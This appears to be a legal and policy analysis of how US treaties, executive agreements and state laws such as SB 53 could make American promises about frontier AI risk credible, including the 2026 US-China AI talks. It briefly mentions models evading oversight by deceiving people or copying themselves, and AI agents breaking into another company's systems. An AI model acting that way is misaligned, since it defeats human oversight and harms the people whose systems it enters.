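Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow the release of a model with more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing 100 people. How to measure that chance is a separate question. A laboratory in San Francisco wants to release a model that exceeds this limit. US law would treat the agreement the same way if it were with the European Union instead of China.

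If the agreement is a treaty, its domestic legal effect depends largely on its wording. A typical text might say that each country "undertakes to ensure" that its developers stay below the ceiling. Under *Medellín*, a court would probably read this as a promise that Congress will act later. Until Congress acted, the laboratory could release the model without breaking federal law, but the release would put the United States in breach of its promise to China. SB 53 would stay in force.

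The treaty could instead say that "no developer shall release" such a model, and the Senate could consent on the understanding that courts would apply the rule directly. The treaty would then bind the developer. The Justice Department could perhaps ask a judge to stop the release, but it would probably need a statute to fine the developer or prosecute its executives. SB 53 would most likely survive, because a developer can stay below the treaty's risk ceiling and still publish a safety framework and report incidents, as SB 53 requires.

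An agreement that Congress approved by statute would be the most reliable way to bind the laboratory. The same statute could set the ceiling, name a regulator, let inspectors in and impose penalties. Its preemption clause would determine what happened to SB 53, as in the FRONTIER Act and the other 2026 bills. Congress could preserve stricter state laws, displace them, or require the states' incident reports to go to the federal regulator as well. A treaty followed by a statute would do the same, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty would first need 67 votes in the Senate.

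If the president made the agreement alone, it would probably not bind the laboratory. The president could use powers that Congress has already granted, for instance to restrict foreign customers' access to the model, as the administration did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. But no existing statute clearly lets a president forbid a release inside the United States because a model is too risky. If the ceiling also covered models for the armed forces, the president would face a separate obstacle, because federal law since 1961 has generally barred commitments to limit American forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress.

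If the president alone made an agreement containing only a ceiling, it would not displace SB 53 either. An agreement about information would be a harder case. The two presidents might promise that only their national regulators would see the results of dangerous-capability tests, for fear that publication would help terrorists or reveal military secrets. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so the Justice Department could argue, as in *Garamendi*, that a state disclosure law was undermining the president's diplomacy. But SB 53 lets companies redact information that would endanger public safety, and *Medellín* confines the president's power to a few traditional subjects. California would probably win, but with less certainty than if the agreement contained only a ceiling.

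A political commitment would not bind the laboratory or affect SB 53, but state law could still give it some force. If the president persuaded companies to write the ceiling into their safety frameworks, SB 53 would require the large ones to follow them, and California could penalize those that did not. New York and Illinois could do the same from January 2027. A company could later remove the ceiling from its framework, but in California it would have to do so publicly. This protection is weak, but the president would lose it by having the state frontier laws struck down.

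### What states can agree with other governments

The Constitution forbids states from making any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". Its Compact Clause also requires them to get Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. In cases about agreements between states, the Supreme Court has required consent only for those that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government's, although the clause, read literally, would cover almost any written arrangement. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec Surviving Constitutional Scrutiny*, most experts believe the same test applies to agreements with foreign governments.

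A court had the chance to apply it in a case about California's carbon market. The state makes large polluters hold a permit for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit and lets them trade the permits. Quebec has a similar system, and since 2014 the two governments have accepted each other's permits. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the arrangement was an illegal treaty or, failing that, a compact without Congress's consent. It claimed that the agreement was binding and joined the laws of the two jurisdictions "in an important area of commercial policy", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. California* (2020).

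Judge William Shubb rejected both claims in March 2020. He found that the agreement did not expand California's regulatory powers, according to SEJ's *Federal Judge Rules California-Quebec Cap-And-Trade Agreement Is Valid*. Legal Planet's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Cap-and-Trade Lawsuit* (2020) points out that California could still change its program or leave the agreement at any time without asking Quebec.

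The administration then argued that California was conducting an independent foreign policy on greenhouse gases and interfering with the president's plan to leave the Paris climate agreement. In July, Shubb rejected that argument too. He held that the government had not shown that California's program "substantially circumscribed or compromised" the president's role in dealing with other governments, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Legal Attack Fails on California-Quebec Climate Pact* (2020) reports. The decision came from a single trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it. But they would have a practical reason to agree, because a ruling against California could have cast doubt on hundreds of agreements that states and cities have made abroad.

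California has since signed agreements with foreign governments that mention AI. In August 2025 Governor Newsom and Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, signed a memorandum on climate and technology. According to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech*, officials expected it to focus largely on green energy, sustainability and AI. Rasmussen called it the most comprehensive agreement Denmark had made with an American state.

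Newsom signed another memorandum of understanding, with the United Kingdom, in February 2026. The California Governor's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) is mostly about climate and clean energy. It mentions AI twice, once among the technologies whose "responsible advancement" the two governments support and once as a subject for research cooperation. It does not mention frontier models, catastrophic risk or SB 53. Britain's energy department and California's environmental agency are responsible for carrying it out. The memorandum lasts five years, creates no legal rights or duties, and lets either side leave with written notice, so it is very unlikely to need Congress's consent.

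In a more ambitious memorandum, California's Office of Emergency Services could agree with the European Commission to exchange information about critical safety incidents. If each side kept full control of its own law and could leave at any time, the agreement would resemble the one with Quebec and would probably be lawful. A promise not to weaken SB 53 without the Commission's approval would be much riskier, because it would give a foreign body a say over California's legislation. If Congress later passed a statute that put the president in charge of sharing such information, even the information-exchange agreement could be preempted under *Crosby*.

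California can also adopt another government's standard without making any agreement. If the United States and China announced a risk ceiling as a political commitment, California's legislature could write the same ceiling into state law. A laboratory in San Francisco would then have to obey it, unless a court found that the state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law.

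## What federal officials have told other governments about AI risk

The United States does not appear to have promised China, the European Union or any other government that it will keep catastrophic AI risk below a stated level. It came closest in 2024, when it promised to help determine when the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, but governments missed the deadline they had set. The Trump administration's main agreements since then have been with China, on warnings about AI incidents and human control of military force.

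| Date | What the United States agreed to | Form | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Help identify thresholds for severe risk (Seoul) | Political commitment | Not withdrawn, but deadline missed |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty, signed but not ratified | Signature stands, but no domestic legal effect |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (with China) | Political commitment | No known withdrawal |
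| February 2026 | Declaration on secure and trustworthy AI (New Delhi) | Political commitment | Stands, but sets no limits |
| September 2026 | A direct channel for AI incidents (with China) | Political commitment | Stands, but details unclear |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action (with China) | Political commitment, as the Treasury secretary described it | Stands |

### The Seoul promise on thresholds

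In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States but not China, met at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes severe risks from models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

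The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* put this more strongly, saying that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". The ministers committed to less than that, since a government can fail to achieve an ambition without breaking a promise.

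Governments had set themselves the task in Seoul of agreeing on risk thresholds, but the Paris summit ended without an agreed set, and the task passed largely to companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised in Seoul to publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk by the time of the Paris summit, and several did so in safety frameworks. California later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

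Even if governments had met the deadline, they would not necessarily have decided how much risk is acceptable. Suppose they had agreed that a model crosses the threshold if it raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 10%. A developer whose model did that would need safeguards. But safeguards that stop 90% of dangerous requests leave far more risk than safeguards that stop 99.99%, and "appropriate mitigations" could mean either.

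### The Council of Europe convention

The United States signed an AI treaty on September 5, 2024, under President Joe Biden. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, had drafted it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither Biden nor Trump completed ratification. An October 2026 Dutch government copy of the treaty's list of parties still shows the American signature but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

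The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member, so at least four more ratifications are needed.

Ratifying the convention would not set a limit on frontier risk in the United States either. The convention requires governments to address risks from private companies, but lets each government choose how. The European Union and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to companies. Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures". The United States has made no declaration, and could choose measures lighter than the convention's principles.

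### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

At the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that about 60 countries endorsed. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Vance's speech is better evidence of a change in American policy than the US refusal to sign the Paris declaration, because he objected to the emphasis on safety itself. The declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and it set no limit on catastrophic risk for the United States to reject. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text contained too little about national security.

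A year later, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the administration did join China and dozens of other countries in a declaration calling for secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration relies on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, led the American delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration is compatible with that position because it gives no international body authority over American companies.

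The US position on AI at the United Nations changed between 2024 and 2026. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed without a vote. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI.

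The administration has still taken some part in these bodies. A Brookings article on the AI summits of summer 2026 reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, represented the United States at working level in a global dialogue on AI governance. In 2025, Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. That system would not restrict the AI models that might help someone build such weapons.

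By the General Assembly of September 2026, the American position was unusual. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI development speed up without government ground rules. The piece is labeled as Gold's view, but the UN vote in February also suggests that the US was isolated.

### Talks with China

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. A Brookings analysis calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according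 to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

Trump reopened the subject of AI with China when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Before the trip, a US official told reporters that the administration wanted to "see if we should establish a channel of communication on AI matters" (Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026)). Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

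Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a more specific result. The Associated Press reported that both governments had announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue due to meet in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). China's Xinhua described the dialogue as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI (*Urgent*, 2026).

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, whereas AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far more capable than any human. The name therefore does not show that the two countries are negotiating over systems beyond human ability.

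In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, and he said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

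A week later, public statements still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the two governments disagree about which incidents are serious, one could keep to the agreement and still not report an event that the other would want to know about.

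No federal law requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, any US warning to the Chinese government would have depended on OpenAI voluntarily telling the federal government.

State law could help fill this gap. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York and Illinois will start collecting their own in January. If Congress preempted these reporting requirements before a federal reporting system was ready, the administration would have less information to share with China.

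Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, a phrase too vague to show how much they agreed to. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

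Bessent gave two versions of the military agreement. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If a commander approved a plan in the morning and an AI system then selected and attacked 200 targets during the day, the operation would satisfy the second version because a human was involved in launching it. The first version would also require a human to take part in each decision to attack.

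Either version is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both restrict only how armed forces use AI, and neither limits how dangerous a model developers can train or release. For example, a pandemic that a terrorist engineered with a chatbot's help would not breach the agreement.

Bessent insisted competition with China would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The two policies are compatible, since governments have often limited particular dangers while competing in other areas, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But together they make the administration unlikely to accept a limit that would slow American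 developers more than Chinese ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami.

### Voluntary reviews at home

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure the state laws later adopted. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The government's own testing of models was voluntary under Biden, whose administration had arrangements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Testing stayed voluntary when the Trump administration replaced the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

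CAISI announced new agreements with developers in May 2026 and said it would "conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", according to Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*. The Washington Examiner notes that officials are not blocking releases under these agreements. CAISI could therefore tell another government how dangerous a model is, if the company agreed, but it could not promise to keep that model off the market.

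Even a voluntary review was controversial inside the administration. In May, Trump put off signing an order on it after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told him that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. Trump issued the order in June and kept the reviews voluntary. It also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

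The White House showed a draft of the review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the document and would give the details only to companies that might take part. The administration finished the framework later that month but had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

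It makes sense to keep some of the framework secret, because a detailed list of the tests for biological weapons knowledge could help a developer train a model to pass them or show a terrorist which abilities matter. But the administration could publish the level of risk at which it would ask a company to delay a release without publishing the tests. Until it does, other governments cannot tell whether the reviews apply a strict standard, a lax one or none.

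Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI task force that Trump announced in October. Foreign officials can ask him about the companies' progress under the voluntary accord, but a company that hires an auditor does not thereby commit to any particular level of safety.

### What Trump said between September and November

Bessent describes American policy more cautiously than Trump does. On September 14, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that during Xi's visit later that month, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi called publicly for AI to remain under human control. The two governments agreed on an alert channel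 at the summit, but Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, reported "no specific new AI developments".

The Justice Department is an odd choice to guard against AI risk. It can prosecute fraud or hacking after the fact, but it cannot test a model before release, and releasing a model that is too dangerous is not a federal crime. Its main work on AI regulation in the past year has been supporting challenges to state laws.

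A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety while announcing the voluntary accord with American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

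Throughout these months, Trump opposed binding rules and remained concerned with the US lead over China, but he went from seeing the danger of AI as a hoax to seeing it as something that needs managing. A foreign government could reasonably expect him to keep resisting regulation, though it would have much less idea how seriously he would take a warning about a particular model.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

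Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in 2026, has asked for more than Trump has been willing to give. In September he said that Britain would act as an honest broker and use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He warned the UN General Assembly about the dangers of unconstrained AI and met Trump the same day. Lawless (2026, *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*) reports that the meeting was friendly and that Trump called Burnham "a natural business person".

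*'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham also announced that Britain was building an AI defense partnership with the United States, although Trump rejects the global rules Burnham wants. The Trump administration has been more willing to cooperate with one ally at a time. In September 2025 the two countries signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum that covers joint AI research and common standards. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), the deal has been only partly revived because the two sides still disagree about Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules.

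On November 30 Burnham set out the proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Trump administration does not appear to have replied publicly by December 5, but it is too soon to treat that as a refusal.

Little in the compact would be new to the United States. Bessent has endorsed human control of the technology, the White House accord calls for outside auditors, and three states require incident reports. If the compact were nonbinding, like the New Delhi declaration, Trump could join it without action by Congress. He would be more likely to object if it created an international body to check American models, or if Britain presented it as a step toward binding rules.

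### Whether any official has stated an acceptable level

No federal official appears to have told another government how much catastrophic risk the United States will accept. The plainest domestic statement was Kevin Hassett's remark about releasing models once "they've been proven safe", but the administration did not adopt that test. In the FRONTIER Act, members of Congress have proposed a test that weighs benefits against risks.

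In June, the administration cut off non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models but did not ban the models for Americans. It must have considered the risk of foreign access too high. A European official could infer from this that the administration will act quickly when it sees a threat to national security, but not how dangerous a model would have to be before the administration kept it from everyone.

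If the unpublished review framework contains a standard, the participating companies know more about the federal government's tolerance for risk than America's allies do.

### Washington, the states and the companies

British diplomats worried about how Burnham's arrival would look and, days before he took office, tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). One would expect them to approach the federal government, because the president controls tariffs, export licenses and intelligence sharing, and US states control none of these.

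Foreign governments also deal with California. Denmark and Britain have signed memoranda with the state, and the European Union has had an office in San Francisco since 2022 to deal with the technology industry. Britain signed its memorandum in the same month that talks on its technology deal with Washington restarted, so it was evidently willing to work with both governments at once.

Governments have sometimes dealt directly with AI developers on frontier safety. As hosts of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea got companies to promise to publish risk thresholds, and that promise led to more results than the one ministers made the next day. These contacts show what each party can deliver, since Washington controls trade and security, California has a binding safety law, and the companies decide when to release their models. They do not show whose promise a foreign government would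 believe if it wanted assurance that those models would stay below a given level of risk.

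## When divided authority makes a promise less believable and when it makes it more so

A government may break a promise because it changed its mind or because it never had the power to keep it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls the first voluntary defection and the second involuntary defection. When Texas refused to reopen Medellín's case, President Bush's administration defected involuntarily, because it wanted the state to comply but could not force it to.

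Dividing authority among a president, Congress, courts and states can make a promise less believable if several of them must act to keep it, since there is a greater chance that one will not. But it can make a promise more believable if several of them must agree to undo it, since a single leader will find it harder to abandon.

### Promises that need approval at home

Putnam describes diplomacy as two games that a leader plays at once, one with foreign governments and one with groups at home. The leader can deliver only agreements that would win enough support at home, and Putnam calls the set of these agreements the "win-set". When the win-set is small, negotiators are more likely to misjudge it and agree to something that one side cannot deliver.

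Putnam's main example is a 1978 summit in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to try for 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on US oil prices by the end of 1980. The Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before Carter did. He could have taken the benefits and done nothing, especially as Congress opposed lifting the controls, but in April 1979 he began to lift them using his administrative powers. Putnam thinks breaking the promise would have done Carter too much political and diplomatic damage. He also found that each government already contained a faction that wanted the policy it had promised.

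The negotiators in Bonn worried less that Carter would deliberately break his promises than that he would be unable to keep them. They had reason to worry, because in trade talks during the 1960s American negotiators had agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused to approve the change.

Putnam counts any group whose cooperation a promise needs among those that must ratify it, even if the group never votes. If a debtor country's unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity plan, for instance, ratification has failed. On AI, these groups would include the developers, since the administration depends on them to learn of the incidents it has agreed to warn China about.

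A small win-set is also an advantage in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Putnam quotes, that negotiators often gain power from being visibly unable to make concessions. While negotiating the Panama Canal treaties, American officials repeatedly told Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the result. A president today could truthfully tell Chinese negotiators that no president can excuse American companies from California's SB 53 in return for a concession. The Chinese would then have some reason to believe that the companies will keep reporting incidents. Schelling also recognized that talks can fail if the other side is unable to give way either.

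### Who can undo a promise

The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. Stability helps a government keep a promise that existing law supports, but makes it harder to keep one that requires a new law.

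A federal limit on AI risk would be hard to enact because it would have to pass the House and the Senate and then get past the president's veto. A later president who disliked the law would face the same obstacles in repealing it. A summit declaration needs only the president's approval, so a president can make one quickly and drop it just as quickly.

States cannot stop Congress from passing a statute, so they are not veto players over federal law. But they can legislate when gridlock keeps Congress from setting a national standard, and the veto players who cause that gridlock have so far also kept Congress from overriding state laws. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium needed to win both chambers and could not keep enough votes in the Senate.

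Governments sometimes use international agreements to make their own policies harder to reverse. Kiesow Cortez proposes that the number of veto players affects how much a government gains from this. A president who wanted a lasting limit on AI risk could try it with a treaty, but it would work only if the treaty were hard to leave, and presidents can usually leave one without asking Congress.

Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a regular, formal role for the legislature makes a democracy's promises more credible. Legislatures nearly always take part in carrying out an agreement, so a deal made without them can fail later, however skillful the diplomats were. According to Alm and Burkhart's review of the book, she found that American attempts to use food aid in ways that required long-term commitments, to countries such as Egypt and India, did not succeed without support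 from Congress. She also found that European countries whose parliaments joined negotiations early, such as Denmark, were much better at carrying out their agreements.

The reviewers were persuaded, but they note that Martin mostly reanalyzes other researchers' data and does not discuss environmental agreements. That omission matters for AI because an agreement on frontier risk, like climate agreements and unlike food aid, would require governments to regulate private companies.

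Presidents may take to Congress only the deals they already mean to keep, in which case Congress itself adds nothing. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, uses this idea to explain why treaties are credible. Winning two thirds of the Senate takes time and political effort, which a president who expected to break the promise would have little reason to spend. Choosing a treaty over an executive agreement therefore signals an intention to comply. By this standard, the administration's recent agreements with China on AI are weak signals because they took little effort to make. But even a strong signal reveals only the intentions of the president who sends it, and another government may worry more about the next president.

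### Whether voters punish a broken promise

A president might also keep a promise for fear that voters would punish breaking it. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis in which each leader can attack, escalate or back down at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs", which grow as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who makes a public threat risks those costs, so the other side has more reason to take the threat seriously. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most because their voters can remove a leader.

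In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to test whether leaders lose public approval at home when they don't carry out a threat. American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then sent no troops. The invasion succeeded in both, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. About half of those who read about the threat disapproved of the president's actions, compared with about a third of the others.

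Audience costs were higher in versions where the president escalated further before backing down. They appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active people. Tomz's preliminary evidence suggests that people disapproved because they cared about the country's or the leader's international reputation.

These experiments show that an empty threat lowers a president's approval somewhat, but a president deciding whether to back down must weigh that loss against the consequences of following through. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare audience costs with the political damage of going to war. If war would be more unpopular than backing down, a president would still back down, and the threat would not be credible.

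Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders avoid threats that clearly commit them, and leave themselves room to retreat.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- Voters care about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat.
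- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end do not understand democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

The first two apply closely to AI. The agreements with China are so vague that voters would struggle to show that a president had broken them. If an American model helped terrorists start a pandemic, voters would be furious whether or not the president had promised China anything.

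Most of this research concerns threats to use force, whereas a limit on AI risk would be a promise of restraint. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that voters who value consistency should also punish a leader who promises not to act and then does. Chaudoin (2012) tested a closer comparison by telling Americans that their leader had broken a trade agreement. People who supported or opposed free trade reacted little, and only those with no opinion on trade cared about the inconsistency.

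If AI is similar, a president could break a promise to limit it without losing many of the supporters who already opposed regulation. Audience costs would matter most among people undecided about regulation, whose number probably shrinks each time an AI incident makes the news. Voters therefore make an American promise on AI only slightly more credible.

### Whether democracies are reliable allies

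Military alliances provide a longer record of democracies keeping or breaking promises. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch 2004) finds that democracies are less reliable at intervening on behalf of their allies, even though their alliances last longer, which others had taken as a sign of reliability. The paper suggests two causes, changes of government and the influence of organized interest groups. Both are present in American AI policy, where Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and companies lobby over AI bills.

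Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied whether alliances between two countries from 1919 to 2001 ended early when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. Nondemocracies were more likely to end an alliance early after such a change, but democracies were not.

Both findings can be true, because a democracy may leave an alliance treaty in force after a change of government and still decline to fight when its ally asks for help. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, doubt that political institutions explain much of either behavior. They find that reliability depends on a country's strategic situation and its opportunities to break its commitments. If the same holds for AI, the race with China would predict American behavior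 better than the structure of American government would.

Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that democracies gain the most from making their commitments formal, because elections and lobbying can undo informal promises most easily. This applies directly to AI, where everything the United States has promised China is informal.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can show when it helps to divide authority. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose another government is deciding whether to restrain its own AI developers in return for an American promise. It gains B if the United States keeps the promise. It loses L if the United States breaks it, because its companies will have fallen behind while the danger from American models remains. If p is the chance that the United States complies, the expected gain from reciprocating is

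pB − (1 − p)L

which is positive when p is greater than L/(B + L). If B is 4 and L is 6, p must exceed 0.6. The threshold depends on the stakes as well as on trust. If inspections let the other government notice a breach early and cut its loss to 2, it would need a p of only about 0.33.

Now suppose that Congress must pass a statute, the Commerce Department must write the rules on time, and the courts must uphold them. If each has a 0.8 chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This is below the threshold, so the other government should refuse, even though each body is fairly reliable. Each would need a chance of about 0.85 to bring the combined chance above the threshold.

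The result is different if either of two laws would be enough to fulfill the promise. Suppose a federal law has a 0.5 chance of securing what the United States promised and a state law has a 0.4 chance. The promise fails only if both laws fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. So p is 0.7 and the other government should reciprocate, although it would not have done so with only one of the laws.

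Both calculations assume that one body or law's success does not affect the chances of the others. In practice the outcomes are often linked. If one party controls Congress and the Commerce Department, both are more likely to act or fail together. In the example with three bodies, such a link raises p, which would be 0.8 if all three always succeeded or failed together.

When either law would be enough, the promise is less believable if the two laws are likely to fall together. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so a ruling that governments may not require developers to publish safety frameworks could strike down both the federal and state requirements. If the state law survived only when the federal one did, p would fall to 0.5. A Commerce Clause ruling would be less damaging because it would leave the federal law in force.

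States may also act because Washington has failed to, which makes them a better backup than the calculation assuming independence implies. In the example, p exceeds 0.6 once the state law works in a little more than one in five of the cases where the federal law fails.

### State laws, preemption, ceilings and floors

Consider a promise that large American developers will report serious safety incidents to a public authority for the next five years. Suppose again that a federal reporting law would have a 0.5 chance of securing this reporting and the state laws a 0.4 chance, ignoring what companies might do voluntarily.

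| Arrangement | Laws that could secure the reports | p | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws without a federal one, as now | State | 0.4 | No |
| Preemption without a federal standard | None | 0 | No |
| Federal ceiling | Federal | 0.5 | No |
| Federal floor | Federal or state | 0.7 | Yes |

Preemption without a federal standard, as in the 2025 moratorium, is the worst option for credibility because it removes the only legal duty to report incidents. Companies might still report voluntarily, but the other government would then be relying on the companies' promise rather than on that of the United States.

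The floor's advantage over the ceiling depends on the assumption that the federal law is equally reliable under both. Supporters of a ceiling could reasonably dispute this, because companies might fight a federal law less if it freed them from state rules, and a law with their support might last longer. If a ceiling raised the federal law's reliability from 0.5 to 0.75, the ceiling would be more credible than the floor. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, though, the promise would be weakest in the first months, before the federal reporting duties began.

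The advantage also depends on what the United States has promised, because state laws can back up only promises that match what those laws require. Present state laws could not secure, for example, a promise to keep every American model below a maximum level of catastrophic risk. A federal floor would make that promise no more credible than a federal ceiling would until some state adopted the same limit.

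### The case for one voice

Some promises fail if even one state doesn't comply. Suppose the United States and the European Union agreed to accept each other's safety audits, so that a French developer audited at home would not need a second audit to sell its model in America. Any state that insisted on its own auditor would break the agreement. If three states had audit laws and each had a 0.8 chance of making an exception, there would be the same 0.51 chance as before that all three would do so. A federal statute that displaced conflicting state audit rules would leave the European Union relying on only one body. If that body also had a 0.8 chance of complying, the European Union should accept the agreement.

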